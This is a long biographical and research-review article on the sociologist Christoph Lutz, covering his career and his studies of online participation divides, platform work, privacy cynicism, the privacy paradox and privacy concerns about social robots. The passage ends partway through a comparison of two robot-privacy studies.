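# Christoph Lutz: career and research on digital inequality, privacy, social robots and AI

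## From Zurich and St. Gallen to a professorship in Oslo

Christoph Lutz is a sociologist of the internet who trained in Switzerland. He is a professor in the Department of Communication and Culture at BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo, where he also co-directs the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society. He studies inequalities in how people use and benefit from the internet, how they manage their privacy, and how they interact with robots and AI systems. He mainly uses surveys and often works with lawyers and management scholars. In June 2026, NORA, a consortium of Norwegian universities and institutes for AI research, gave him its Award for Diversity in AI, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Won award for diversity in AI* (2026).

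Digital inequality, his oldest subject, has three levels: access to the internet, skills and uses, and the benefits people get from being online. A pensioner who has a good connection but only reads the news has access, but may well be disadvantaged at the other two levels. The platform economy is work, rental and services arranged through online platforms such as Upwork, Uber or Airbnb. Lutz's earlier papers mostly call it the sharing economy. A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people socially, such as in homes, care or education, so the term excludes chatbots and welding arms.

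### A doctorate in management

Lutz earned his first degree, a licentiate (Lic. phil.) in sociology, from the University of Zurich in 2010. Switzerland has since replaced the licentiate with the master's. In BI Norwegian Business School's *Employee Interview #1 Christoph Lutz*, he recalled noticing during those years that he enjoyed research. He then did a nine-month internship in Madrid, after which the University of St. Gallen offered him a doctoral position.

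Lutz worked at the Institute for Media and Communications Management at St. Gallen, a university best known for business and economics. Miriam Meckel, a communication scholar at the institute, supervised him, with the sociologist Anabel Quan-Haase as second supervisor. His dissertation from those four years, *Online but Still not Taking Part?* (2015), is about why some Germans with internet access create and share things online while others do not. It consists of a long framing chapter and three articles: a review of earlier research, a test of a statistical model on survey data, and a study based on focus groups and online communities. DIVSI, a German institute concerned with trust and security on the internet, supported the research, and the research firm Sinus worked with the team on the focus groups.

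He also attended summer schools at Essex and with the Digital Methods Initiative, and learned statistics along the way. The technique most important to his later work is structural equation modeling, which estimates a chain of influences together. A researcher can use it to examine whether older people post less simply because they are older or because they worry more about privacy. The answer depends on the chain of influences the researcher specified at the start, and with a single survey, the researcher has to assume which way each influence runs.

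For the last phase, Lutz moved to the Oxford Internet Institute on a mobility grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, with Grant Blank as his guest supervisor. He recalls the stay as a year abroad, and his BI Norwegian Business School staff page, *Christoph Lutz*, dates it to 2015. Blank and Lutz later studied who uses which social media platforms in the United Kingdom and presented that work in 2016.

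St. Gallen approved the thesis for printing on 2 November 2015. Some biographies, including the one on the Weizenbaum Institut's *Christoph Lutz* page, give his degree as "Dr. oec.", a doctorate in economics. The degree on the thesis title page is "Doctor of Philosophy in Management", and BI also lists a PhD, so PhD is the safer label.

### Oslo and the Nordic Centre

Lutz moved to Norway through Christian Fieseler, whom he calls a former mentor. Fieseler needed a postdoctoral fellow for the Nordic Centre just as Lutz was finishing his thesis. Lutz had never been to Norway and thought "why not?" Fieseler had made a similar move a little earlier. He received his doctorate from St. Gallen in 2008, stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, and joined BI in 2014, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a faculty associate.

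Lutz started in Oslo in 2016. BI lists him as assistant professor until 2018, while also holding a research post at the University of Leipzig, then as associate professor until 2022 and as full professor since. (In the interview he said he applied for the associate professorship three or four years after arriving, which does not fit BI's dates.) He did not give his inaugural speech as professor until November 2023. In November and December 2021, he was a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, in a group on work and cooperation in the sharing economy. A year earlier, he had organised an online symposium on the digital economy with Volker Stocker, a researcher at the institute.

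The Nordic Centre was new when Lutz moved to Oslo. Kateryna Maltseva, a founding member who took her doctorate there, joined at its start in 2016, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Nordic Centre for Internet and Society (NCIS)*. The centre studies how new internet technologies affect working life and society. Its central aim is to explore "the re-invention of work and working life" in a networked environment, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Nordic Centre for Internet and Society*. Lutz's dissertation is about blogs, wikis and social media, but within two years of the move he was writing about Airbnb guests and people who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The centre's emphasis on work probably explains the change.

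Public research grants have paid for the centre's larger projects:

- Ps2Share, an EU Horizon 2020 project on participation, privacy and power in the sharing economy. Lutz co-wrote several of its reports in 2017, one of them from a survey of 6,111 Europeans that also covered people who had never heard of such platforms.
- "Future Ways of Working in the Digital Economy", a four-year project with money from the Research Council of Norway. Lutz worked on its privacy and inequality side.
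- "Algorithmic Accountability", about how companies, regulators and users should deal with algorithms that nobody can fully understand. The Research Council of Norway gave it NOK 10 million, to last until the end of 2023. BI Norwegian Business School's *Senter for internett og samfunn*, the centre's Norwegian news page, names Fieseler, Lutz, Bucher and Alexander Buhmann as the BI team.
- Artsformation, a second Horizon 2020 project, which Fieseler led. It looked at what the arts can do for people whom digital change leaves behind, and closed with a summit in Brussels in September 2023.

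Fieseler built up the centre and directed it, and Lutz joined him as co-director while still an associate professor. The current staff list on BI Norwegian Business School's *Nordic Centre for Internet and Society* page gives Lutz and Eliane Bucher as co-directors and Fieseler only as a professor. The change had probably happened by October 2024, when the centre's news items were already using those titles for Lutz and Fieseler. The Berkman Klein Center still describes Fieseler as a director, which is out of date.

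The two men also teach a master's course together, "Doing Digital Business", on start-ups and business models, and took its students to Berlin in 2023. Lutz has also taught a bachelor's course on social media in which students act as strategy consultants to a charity or public institution.

### Who he works with

Lutz rarely publishes alone, and his regular co-authors fall into groups by subject. The acknowledgements in his dissertation show which of them he already knew at St. Gallen.

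| Collaborators | Shared subject | How far back the tie goes |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Pieter Hoffmann, Giulia Ranzini | Privacy cynicism; with Hoffmann, also political participation online | St. Gallen |
| Christian Fieseler, Eliane Bucher | Work on online platforms | St. Gallen |
| Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux | Robots, privacy and law | St. Gallen |
| Eduard Fosch-Villaronga | Robots and law | At least 2017 |
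| Gemma Newlands | Platform work and the status of occupations | At least 2017 |
| Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi | AI and work, bias in AI | At least 2023 |
| Cristina Miguel | Short-term rentals, digital nomads | At least 2024 |

Lutz thanked Hoffmann for guiding his research, much of which went into the thesis, and the two were still publishing together in 2026. Hoffmann is now a professor at Leipzig, the university where Lutz held his second post. The two worked with Ranzini, another colleague from Meckel's institute, on privacy cynicism, an attitude of mistrust, uncertainty, powerlessness and resignation towards data handlers that makes protecting one's privacy seem futile.

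The other half of the work with Hoffmann is about politics on Facebook and nearly always uses German survey data. One study, presented in 2017, covered 967 users under 30 and applied the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they believe most others disagree with them. Users with more mixed networks were more likely to think that opinion was against them, and those users censored themselves more. In a later survey of 1,012 users, less agreeable and less conscientious people more often argued back when a political discussion turned hostile, and also more often muted or unfriended the offender. The data are self-reported and come from one country and one platform. They show which traits and habits go together, but not whether a mixed network causes people to keep quiet.

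Fieseler and Bucher came from the same institute too, so the centre's first director and both of its current ones are former St. Gallen colleagues. Tamò-Larrieux, who has a background in law and economics, was at another institute of the university. She and Lutz gave a joint talk in 2016, and Fosch-Villaronga, who works on the regulation of robots and AI, joined them a year later. In 2020 the three ran a workshop on overtrust, the tendency to rely on a robot more than is warranted, at RO-MAN, one of the main conferences on human–robot interaction. Tamò-Larrieux, Fosch-Villaronga and Hoffmann are now affiliates of the Nordic Centre.

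Newlands, a sociologist of work, wrote the Ps2Share reports on power with Lutz and Fieseler, and has since studied with Lutz how the British public ranks hundreds of occupations, from established ones to food courier and travel influencer. Jarrahi, at the University of North Carolina, edited a journal issue on AI and work with Lutz and three American colleagues. Miguel, who visited the centre in spring 2024, has studied digital nomads, people who work remotely while travelling, with Lutz and others. The topic is among the furthest from his core subjects. The team used 20 interviews, observation and a Reddit forum to group nomads' romantic problems into conflicts over attitudes, location, time and money.

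### What the "top two percent" measures

BI Norwegian Business School has also announced, in *Research with impact*, that Lutz is among the top two percent of the world's most-cited researchers in Communication & Media Studies. This almost certainly refers to a list that John Ioannidis of Stanford University compiles with staff of the publisher Elsevier, because BI used the same "top 2 percent" wording for that list in *BI faculty among world's most cited researchers* (2021). Lutz was not on it then, although nine BI researchers appeared in the career-long ranking and 14 in the single-year ranking.

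The list starts from Scopus, Elsevier's database of scientific publications, and takes everyone with at least five full papers in it. Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues (2019), in *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field*, set out the score. It combines six numbers:

- total citations
- the h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each)
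- a version of the h-index that adjusts for co-authors
- citations to papers the researcher wrote alone
- citations to papers written alone or as first author
- citations to papers written alone, as first author or as last author

The score adds up ln(x + 1) / ln(max + 1) for each of the six numbers x, where max is the highest value any scientist has reached. Each part runs from 0 to 1 and the total from 0 to 6. The logarithm shrinks differences between high values. With the 2017 maximum of 259,310 citations, going from 1,000 to 2,000 citations adds less than 0.06 to the first part.

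Researchers make the list if they are in the top 2 percent of their subfield or among the top 100,000 in all of science. Out of nearly 11 million researchers, the August 2025 edition included about 230,000 on the career-long list and 236,000 on the single-year list, according to *Science-wide mapping of institutions based on affiliated authors' impact and research integrity proxies* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2026).

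Comparison within a subfield matters a good deal for someone like Lutz. In the 2019 data, the median author in communication and textual studies had 32 career citations, against 141 in clinical medicine, so a ranking across all of science would place most communication scholars far down. Career totals also favour people who have published for decades, and the single-year list removes much of that advantage.

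The score's weighting of author positions is harder to interpret for Lutz. It gives credit for last place because the last author is usually the senior scientist in a laboratory. When a paper lists only Hoffmann and Lutz, in that order, Lutz gets this credit however they divided the work. He is also the last author on several recent papers with larger teams.

A place on the list is good evidence that other researchers cite Lutz's work far more than is usual in his field. The score counts all citations alike, whether researchers cite a paper to build on it, to use its questionnaire or to disagree with it. In 2026 Ioannidis and colleagues, who make the list, wrote that they worried that universities and others apply such rankings, including their own, "indiscriminately and excessively". In 2016 Lutz himself, with Hoffmann and Meckel, mapped the contacts of Swiss management scholars on ResearchGate,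 a social network for academics, and compared each scholar's position there with the usual citation counts. They did this because, as critics had pointed out, such counts largely leave out the social side of science, including the connections that help a researcher to get ahead.

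## Digital inequality: who takes part online and who gains from platform work

Lutz's main argument about inequality is that getting people online does not remove it. People with equally good connections still differ in what they do online and what they gain from it, and much of the difference is related to age, education and social background. His dissertation is mostly about what people do online, while his later work on platforms and digital status is more about what they gain.

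Many early writers on the internet expected it to narrow gaps in participation. According to the mobilisation thesis, cheap and easy communication would draw in people who had never taken part in politics or public life. Platform work raises a similar hope, since someone without qualifications or local contacts can in principle earn money from a laptop. Supporters of the rival reinforcement thesis expect people who are already active to use the internet for their causes and everyone else to use it for entertainment, so that the old gaps stay or widen.

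In 2015 Lutz judged that the reinforcement thesis had the most evidence. He relied partly on a 2009 meta-analysis in which Boulianne pooled 38 studies and found that internet use did hardly any harm to political engagement but had no clear and strong benefit either. This finding is a good reason to doubt a strong mobilisation thesis, but it is weaker support for reinforcement because a small average effect does not show which groups gained.

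The participation divide is the gap between social groups in creating and sharing things online, among people who already have access. In *The Participation Divide*, an early study of the idea, Hargittai and Walejko (2008) found that relatively few young adults used the new ways to share their work.

### Five kinds of participation

Researchers used "online participation" very loosely, and some even counted looking up a politician's name. For the dissertation's first article, Lutz, Hoffmann and Meckel searched four databases in February 2013 for papers with words such as "online" and "participation" in the title. They kept 194 of 1,788 hits and sorted them by area of life:

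- politics and civic life, such as signing petitions or writing a political blog (132 papers)
- education, such as online courses (20)
- business, such as rating or selling products (15)
- culture, such as posting videos or making art together (15)
- health, such as self-help forums (12)

The dominance of politics is probably somewhat exaggerated, because political scientists routinely put "participation" in their titles, while someone writing about a forum for cancer patients may well not.

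The sorting is useful because the divide differs between areas. Men tend to be more active in online politics, but women are more active in health forums. Higher-status patients also take part more in health forums, yet lower-status patients report benefiting more from them. This complicates Lutz's position, because those who take part least do not always gain least. However, the evidence on health comes from only 12 papers.

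### The dispute between Schradie and Blank

Jen Schradie and Grant Blank disagreed about how far social status explains who creates content online. Schradie (2011) used a representative American survey and found that people with more income and education were more likely to create and share content. Blank (2013) used a representative British survey and split content into three types. He found that well-educated people produced more political content, that status made no difference to "skilled" content such as blogs and websites, and that people on lower incomes were more likely to post social and entertainment content such as photos and videos.

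Schradie replied that large inequalities persisted, and that the field needed better theory to explain why status mattered for some content but not other content. As Lutz and his co-authors point out, both accepted that a participation divide existed but disagreed about its shape. They also used data from different countries, so both could be right.

### Testing the path from background to posting

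In the dissertation's second article, Hoffmann, Lutz and Meckel tried to supply the missing theory. They drew on social cognitive theory, in which the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people's surroundings shape their beliefs about what they can do, and that these beliefs shape what they do. The central belief is self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to do a particular thing.

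In August 2013 the team invited 4,089 members of a German online panel to take a survey, and 1,488 responded. Quotas kept the sample close to the adult population in age, gender and region. The survey left out the roughly 15 percent of Germans who were offline, so it covers differences in how people use the internet but not in who has access to it.

Respondents rated how well they could publish on a blog or Twitter, upload a video, and write or edit a Wikipedia article. They also answered three questions about privacy concern and reported how often they created Blank's three types of content. Most created little content, and about half never published texts or comments or joined discussions in online communities.

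Education and social content make a good example of how the model works. More educated users were more confident, and more confident users posted more. But among people with the same age, gender, confidence and privacy concern, the more educated ones posted less. Leaving aside the small route through privacy concern, the overall effect is:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of education on confidence × effect of confidence on posting)

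The direct effect is negative and the product in brackets is positive, so they partly cancel out. A researcher who looked only at the total could conclude that education hardly matters. Hoffmann, Lutz and Meckel suggest that educated people are less interested in socialising and entertainment online.

Older users were less confident and posted less as a result. They also posted less social and skilled content than younger users who were equally confident. The team concluded that the age gap accounts for most of the participation divide. Women were less confident than men, and education explained only part of that difference. Once the model included confidence, gender had no direct effect on any of the three types of content.

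Privacy concern mattered much less. The squared correlations give the share of variation that two measures have in common, before the model takes other factors into account:

| | Skilled content | Social and entertainment content | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Privacy concern | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Confidence shares 42 percent of its variation with social content, while privacy concern shares only 7 percent. In the full model, users worried about privacy posted slightly less social content but slightly more political content. The team guesses that people who follow politics also know more about privacy risks, but the model could not test this because it had no measure of political interest.

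The team compared three versions of the model. In one, age, gender and education could influence content only through confidence and privacy concern. Adding a direct path from each of these three factors to each of the three types of content cut the chi-square statistic, a measure of misfit, from 924 to 633. These background factors therefore seem to influence content partly, but not entirely, through confidence.

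The team had to assume that confidence leads people to post content, and this direction is doubtful. Someone who posts videos every week will become confident about posting them, and Bandura's own theory allows for this. The questions about confidence also closely resemble those about behaviour. One confidence question concerns the ability to publish a video, while a behaviour question concerns how often people share photos and videos. This overlap may explain some of the strong link. A study that followed the same people over several years, or tested a training course, would provide better evidence. *Digital Divides in Political Participation* (Hoffmann and Lutz, 2019) later applied the same theory to political participation.

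The thesis also reports that its measures of skilled and social content were not clearly distinct. By the usual test, the average share of variation that a measure explains in its own questions should be higher than its squared correlation with any other measure. The average was 0.74 for skilled content and 0.55 for social content, but the squared correlation between the two was 0.83. The team kept the measures separate to match Blank's scheme, so any difference between their results deserves little weight. The negative direct effect of education is a safer finding because it appears for both.

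The survey partly supports both Schradie and Blank. Confidence was associated with all three types of content and was higher among younger, male and more educated users, which fits Schradie's view that inequality affects all three. Education had a negative direct effect on social content, which supports Blank, but no direct effect on political content, where Blank had found a highly educated elite.

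The article cannot settle the matter, mainly because the team did not ask about income, which was central to Blank's finding on social content. The team also counted easier activities as "skilled" content, namely publishing texts and comments, commenting on other people's contributions and joining discussions, whereas Blank counted blogs and websites. The article's best contribution is to show how an overall effect of status can hide opposing influences.

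### Seven milieus

Surveys of this kind give little insight into why people stay silent. For the third article, published as *A social milieu approach to the online participation divides in Germany* (2016), Lutz used 12 focus groups of eight people each in September 2014, half in Berlin and half in Frankfurt. In October, the 96 participants spent ten days in online communities, where they did a small task each day, such as describing their internet use.

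The groups came from seven milieus, or sets of people with similar resources, tastes and attitudes, which DIVSI had already identified in national surveys. The idea of milieus owes much to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described society as divided by taste and culture as well as by wealth. "Natives" and "immigrants" here refer to how comfortable people are using the internet, not to their nationality.

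| Milieu | Share | Who they are | How they take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersed natives | 16% | Under 40, highly educated, often in media or creative jobs | Blogs, communities, selling their own work; rarely politics |
| Selective natives | 16% | About 40 on average, highest incomes | Quick and useful things, such as rating products |
| Entertainment-oriented natives | 12% | About 42 on average, mostly less educated | Hobby forums, Facebook, buying and selling |
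| Detached immigrants | 10% | Mostly 30 to 50, highly educated | Occasional petitions, or posts to help their family |
| Skeptical immigrants | 9% | About 45 on average, middle incomes | Social and environmental causes, usually to support offline work |
| Law-and-order outsiders | 10% | About 51 on average, low to middle incomes | Mostly reading, with a few comments on health or hobbies |
| Internet-distanced outsiders | 27% | About 62 on average, low incomes | Hardly at all |

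The selective natives and the detached immigrants are two well-off milieus that make up about a quarter of the population. Many of their members could post online but choose not to because they lack the time or interest, and Lutz argues that staying out suits them. By contrast, a 70-year-old pensioner in Frankfurt wanted to discuss housing, schools and taxes online and thought it dangerous to exclude citizens like him. A survey that only counts posts would put him in the same category as a busy executive, even though only the pensioner wants to take part.

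Lutz et al. later used the material from the 96 participants to distinguish eight types of participation and non-participation by activity, agency and social value. The scheme covers boycotts and self-censorship, as well as involuntary or destructive participation.

Lutz proposed that age and attitudes matter more than status for the amount, variety and kind of online participation. He offered this as something for others to test. It needs testing because DIVSI had partly defined the milieus by people's internet use and attitudes to data protection, so some difference between them in online behaviour was bound to appear. The largest milieu, with 27 percent of the population, had a single focus group of eight. Lutz also relied on the discussion guide and his own repeated reading of the transcripts, without a formal coding scheme.

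The names of the milieus were another problem, because the thesis aims to describe participation without judging it. Journal reviewers called the wording "normatively charged", and Lutz revised the manuscript in response. The table uses the milder labels, but "careless hedonists" and "efficient performers" still appear in the thesis's conclusion. The description of the entertainment-oriented natives still includes "clumsiness" and "lowbrow".

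Hoffmann drew on the focus groups in *Does the net divide our society?* (2015), a commentary for the University of St. Gallen. He argued that motivation matters at least as much as knowledge and self-confidence, and that this divide is therefore harder to close than the gap in access. He also wrote that the divide is not a question of age, because worries and uncertainty occur in all age groups. This is hard to reconcile with the survey he had just published with Lutz, unless he meant that age is only one factor. Lutz also found a clear age effect in the focus groups.

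### Who gets what from platform work

In Oslo, Lutz applied the same scheme to paid work. He led the part of the project "Future Ways of Working in the Digital Economy" that dealt with inequality and status, and BI Norwegian Business School's *Life and Career Crafting* sets out its plan. Access covers devices and infrastructure, use covers the kind of platform work that people from different backgrounds do, and the benefits and harms include whether someone can make a living from the work and sees it as a long-term career.

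Newlands and Lutz studied the devices used by 606 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in the United States and India, in *Crowdwork and the mobile underclass* (2020). A "mobile underclass" is made up of people who depend on their phones to get online. Most statistics count someone with only a phone as connected, but tasks that involve long typed answers or several open web pages are hard to do on a small screen. If the better-paid tasks need a computer, a worker can be online and still have little access to the income.

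BI Norwegian Business School cites Hoang, Blank and Quan-Haase (2020), collaborators on the project, on the kinds of work people do. They found strong social stratification among people who take part in the platform economy. Masoumi Dinan and Lutz (2025) found something similar for short-term rentals such as Airbnb. According to BI, their survey in the United States and the United Kingdom showed that younger people viewed these platforms more favourably and were more likely to use them, and that use also varied with education and income. These results count against the idea that platforms are equally open to everyone. Platforms may still help some outsiders, but testing that would require comparing people's incomes before and after they join.

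Lutz and colleagues studied alienation among 460 microworkers, who do small online tasks. Alienation is the feeling of being cut off from one's work and its purpose, and workers can feel it even when the pay is acceptable.

Platform workers may also lose out on respect. Newlands and Lutz had 2,429 people in the United Kingdom rate 576 occupations for prestige and for value to society. The list included ride-hail drivers, couriers and freelance care workers who find clients online. BI Norwegian Business School reports that digital occupations scored lower on both measures than comparable but more established ones. This suggests that the low ratings are not simply due to driving or delivery already being low-status work.

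The cause of the gap is less clear. People may look down on the work itself or know little about jobs that are still new. They may also dislike the companies, since the occupations come with examples such as Uber and Deliveroo. The ratings measure public opinion, not workers' earnings. Lutz and Newlands used the data again in a 2026 chapter to study how views of platform work depend on gender, age, ethnicity and social position.

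### Digital status

Lutz's newest project moves from the status of occupations to the status of individuals online. DISTINCT (Digital Status and Its Social and Technological Construction) runs from summer 2026 to summer 2030. The Research Council of Norway is paying NOK 12 million of the NOK 13.6 million budget through FRIPRO, its competitive scheme for research that scientists propose themselves. Lutz leads the project, with partners at HEC Paris and the universities of Zurich, Lausanne, Leiden and Leipzig.

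Digital status is a person's standing online, as shown by markers such as Uber ratings, LinkedIn endorsements, likes or blue checkmarks. The project described in BI Norwegian Business School's *BI awarded NOK 12 million to research digital status* (2026) will study how different social groups read these markers and how people turn them into advantages offline, such as a better job or useful contacts. It will also examine how generative AI models assess a person's status, and whether they repeat existing social biases or create new forms of exclusion. In 2024, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands compared GPT-4's ratings of occupations with human ratings.

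BI Norwegian Business School describes the project as building directly on his research on digital inequality and privacy. The project also connects to his dissertation, whose framing chapter included a model of how people gain power and status in online communities. In a more closely related study, Hoffmann and Lutz (2025) surveyed German Facebook users and found that those who presented themselves assertively were more likely to express political views. Young and male users were the most likely to present themselves this way. If other users reward assertiveness with likes and followers, people who are already comfortable promoting themselves will gain more status.

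The dissertation could show who posts online, but not whether they benefit from it. DISTINCT is meant to address that gap. The hard part will be separating the effect of a marker, such as a rating, from the effect of the quality it is supposed to reflect. A freelancer with excellent ratings may get more work because of the ratings or because she is good at the job. An experiment could test this by having people choose between profiles that differ only in their ratings.

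## Privacy concerns and behaviour, from websites to social robots

In Lutz's dissertation survey, concern about privacy was only weakly related to how much people posted online. Other researchers had noticed a similar gap for years: people said they worried about their data, but few deleted cookies or restricted their privacy settings. In 2006 Susan Barnes named this the privacy paradox. Researchers still disagree about whether it exists and what causes it, and Lutz's own results are mixed. In 2020 he reported a paradox for social robots but none among German internet users, and in 2021 he reported none for robots either.

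### Weighing benefits against risks

The most common explanation for why people share data despite privacy concerns is the privacy calculus, in which people weigh a service's benefits against its risks. Someone who dislikes Facebook's data collection may stay because her friends are there, and her concern is still real even though the benefits outweigh it. There is decent evidence for this explanation. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, cite earlier work in which the perceived benefits of Facebook predicted what people disclosed better than their privacy concerns did. They also cite a German study of a COVID-19 contact tracing app, in which privacy concerns deterred people less when they saw large benefits in the app.

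The main objection is that people rarely know enough to weigh the risks and benefits. In *Privacy cynicism*, Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) argued that many users lack the skills to judge what a company might do with their data. They also doubted two other explanations. Trust cannot explain much if people distrust Google and Facebook but use them anyway, and ignorance of the risks is hard to reconcile with such widespread worry.

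The privacy calculus is also hard to refute. If researchers infer the benefits from someone's use of a service, any behaviour fits the theory, so they need to measure the benefits separately.

Advertisers and retailers have used the privacy paradox to argue against regulation, according to a summary of Nora Draper's work from the journal *Policy & Internet*. If consumers knowingly trade their data for services, governments have less reason to step in.

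### Is the paradox an artefact of measurement?

Many early studies asked people how worried they were about online privacy in general, then looked at a specific behaviour, such as whether they used their real name. One would expect only a weak link between such different measures, because someone may worry about data brokers but see no harm in using their real name on a site for old classmates.

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this in a survey of 1,398 American social media users in early 2023. They compared worries about other users with steps people took against other users, such as limiting posts to certain contacts, and separately compared worries about companies and governments with steps against those institutions. In both cases, people who worried more protected themselves more. A one standard deviation increase in concern went with a 0.22 standard deviation increase in protection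 against other users and a 0.24 standard deviation increase in protection against institutions.

The team concluded that there was no paradox, and better measurement does rule out the strict version, in which concern and behaviour are unrelated. But the correlation between concern about institutions and protection against them was 0.25, so the two shared only about 6 percent of their variation. The average respondent scored above the midpoint of the scale for concern and below it for protection. The scales are not directly comparable, but many worried people evidently do little to protect themselves, and this looser version of the paradox still needs explaining.

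### Giving up on privacy

Some people may do little to protect their privacy because they think it would not help. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They regard this resignation as a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

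Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini had proposed privacy cynicism three years earlier. They took the idea partly from research on workplaces, where employees who distrust their employer but depend on it become cynical in order to keep going. A cynical internet user does not deny the risk. She decides that it is out of her hands, which lets her keep using the service without feeling that she is contradicting herself. The concept has four dimensions:

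- mistrust, the belief that online services look after their own interests at users' expense
- uncertainty about what happens to one's data
- powerlessness, the feeling that one cannot influence it
- resignation, the conclusion that there is no point in trying

The team illustrated these with the focus groups and online communities that Lutz had used for his work on milieus. One participant said that hiding one's digital footprint would mean dropping out and living in the mountains. Another, who worked on other people's computers, described customers who stressed how important security software was and then handed over their passwords and credit card details. He thought experienced users knew that encrypting everything was too much effort. His view fitted the theory poorly, because Hoffmann and colleagues mostly expected cynicism among people with few skills. They had also searched the transcripts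 for statements that fitted their concept, so the quotations illustrate cynicism but don't show how common it is.

For *Data capitalism and the user*, Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini (2020) developed a questionnaire on privacy cynicism and used it in a German survey. The survey took place in 2017 and had 1,008 respondents, according to Grant's (2021) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The researchers treated cynicism as several related attitudes, so they could relate each one separately to concerns, internet skills, bad experiences and protective behaviour. Powerlessness was the most widespread attitude and resignation the least. Skilled users were less cynical overall but just as mistrustful. People who had experienced a privacy threat tended to be more cynical, although their mistrust did not seem to come from that experience.

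Respondents who worried more also protected themselves more, so the team found no privacy paradox. According to Wang and colleagues, resignation was the only one of the four dimensions associated with less protection. Many Germans felt powerless, but resignation was the rarest of the four attitudes, so giving up probably explains the behaviour of only a minority. In *Revisiting the role of privacy cynicism in explaining privacy protection behavior* (2023), Masur registered a plan to repeat the survey.

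Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini also predicted that concern would lead to less action among cynical people, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study by van Ooijen and others in which people who felt more vulnerable to data breaches protected themselves more if they were not cynical, but less if they were. In Wang and colleagues' own survey, however, concern was slightly more closely tied to protection among cynics.

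I would not count this heavily against the theory, because Wang and colleagues measured cynicism with three questions about a lack of motivation to protect one's privacy. The questions came from research on "privacy fatigue", which Ranzini, Lutz and Hoffmann treat as a separate concept in a later chapter, also called *Privacy cynicism*. People who scored high on these questions were also slightly less worried than others, whereas the theory is about people who are worried and have given up.

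### From attitudes to outside constraints

A critic could say that the concept of privacy cynicism treats users' attitudes as the problem, when those attitudes may be a symptom of real powerlessness. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini largely accepted this in *Inequalities in privacy cynicism* (2024). They describe five kinds of constraint on what users can do: interpersonal, cultural, technological, economic and political. These constraints affect some social groups more than others, so cynicism is unequally distributed too. They also suggest a vicious circle, in which feeling powerless makes people more vulnerable to the constraints that caused the feeling.

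One focus group participant had already complained about banks that push customers towards online accounts, a constraint that skill and motivation cannot remove. The 2016 paper treated such remarks mainly as signs of an attitude. By 2024 the research treated the constraints as the cause and cynicism as a common response to them, a view close to Draper and Turow's. Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini also edited a set of ten articles on resignation and cynicism with Draper and Turow, according to the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society's *Special theme in Big Data & Society on Digital Resignation and Privacy Cynicism*.

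Individual differences still matter despite the shift. People who face the same banks and platforms differ in how much they protect themselves, and in the German survey, skills and experience were related to some of that difference. But the shift does change the remedy, since training users will not help much if they have no real alternative to the service. The vicious circle is harder to assess, because researchers would have to follow the same people for years to see whether feeling powerless comes before or after a loss of control.

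### Why robots raise more than data protection

A website cannot drive into a bedroom. A social robot may be able to, and it carries cameras, microphones and other sensors with it. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2020), in *The Robot Privacy Paradox*, distinguish three types of privacy that this puts at risk:

| Type | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Physical | A robot entering private rooms or using personal belongings |
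| Institutional informational | Manufacturers, government agencies or data brokers collecting and passing on data |
| Social informational | Other people, such as hackers or stalkers, getting information through the robot |

Relationships with robots add to the privacy risk, because people readily treat a robot with a face or a furry body as a companion and may tell it things they would not type into a form. A robot's body can also mislead people about what it senses. When Lee and colleagues interviewed people about Snackbot, a workplace robot, many confused what it could see and hear with what it could infer from that, and because of its humanlike shape they did not expect it to sense things behind it. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention to use the Robot?* (2022) cites preliminary results by Tonkin and colleagues that people had fewer privacy concerns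 about a system with a humanlike body than about one without a body. The features that let a robot collect more information may therefore also reduce people's concern about privacy.

In 2019, Lutz, Schöttler and colleagues reviewed the research on robots and privacy. Publications had increased since 2015 in several disciplines, but most of the work was conceptual and very few researchers had used surveys, so little was known about what ordinary people thought. One small exception was a study by Krupp and colleagues, who ran focus groups with 13 people about telepresence robots, which let someone see and move around a distant place. The participants raised informational concerns 106 times and physical ones 60 times.

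More recent work has moved towards care. A 2025 chapter by Lutz, Miguel and others, listed by BI Norwegian Business School, covers systems that monitor older or frail people at home. These systems can help people live independently for longer, but the authors warn that the monitoring may also make surveillance seem normal.

### Two robot studies, two answers

Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux studied robots twice, with similar participants and opposite conclusions. Both times they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

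| | 2020 survey | 2021 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Date of data collection | June 2016 | December 2018 |
| People in the analysis | 480 | 292 |
| Average age | 34 | 35 |
| Robot | Photos of several social robots | Description of one fictional robot, MIMO |
| What varied | Respondents' own level of concern | The privacy risks of the robot, assigned at random |
| Measure of benefits | Five questions about tasks for robots | One question about robots in general |
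| Effect on intention to use | None that was statistically significant | 0.65 points lower for the riskier robot, on a five-point scale |

Survey respondents worried most about institutional privacy, where their concern averaged 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.17 for social privacy and 2.22 for physical privacy. The authors warn against reading too much into these gaps, because some questions described worse risks than others. Also, the physical privacy question that worried respondents most was about the robot damaging or dirtying their belongings, which has little to do with privacy.

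None of the three types of concern had a significant effect on whether people wanted a robot. Their interest depended instead on how they saw the benefits and whether they thought friends and other important people would approve. Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux concluded that benefits override privacy concerns.

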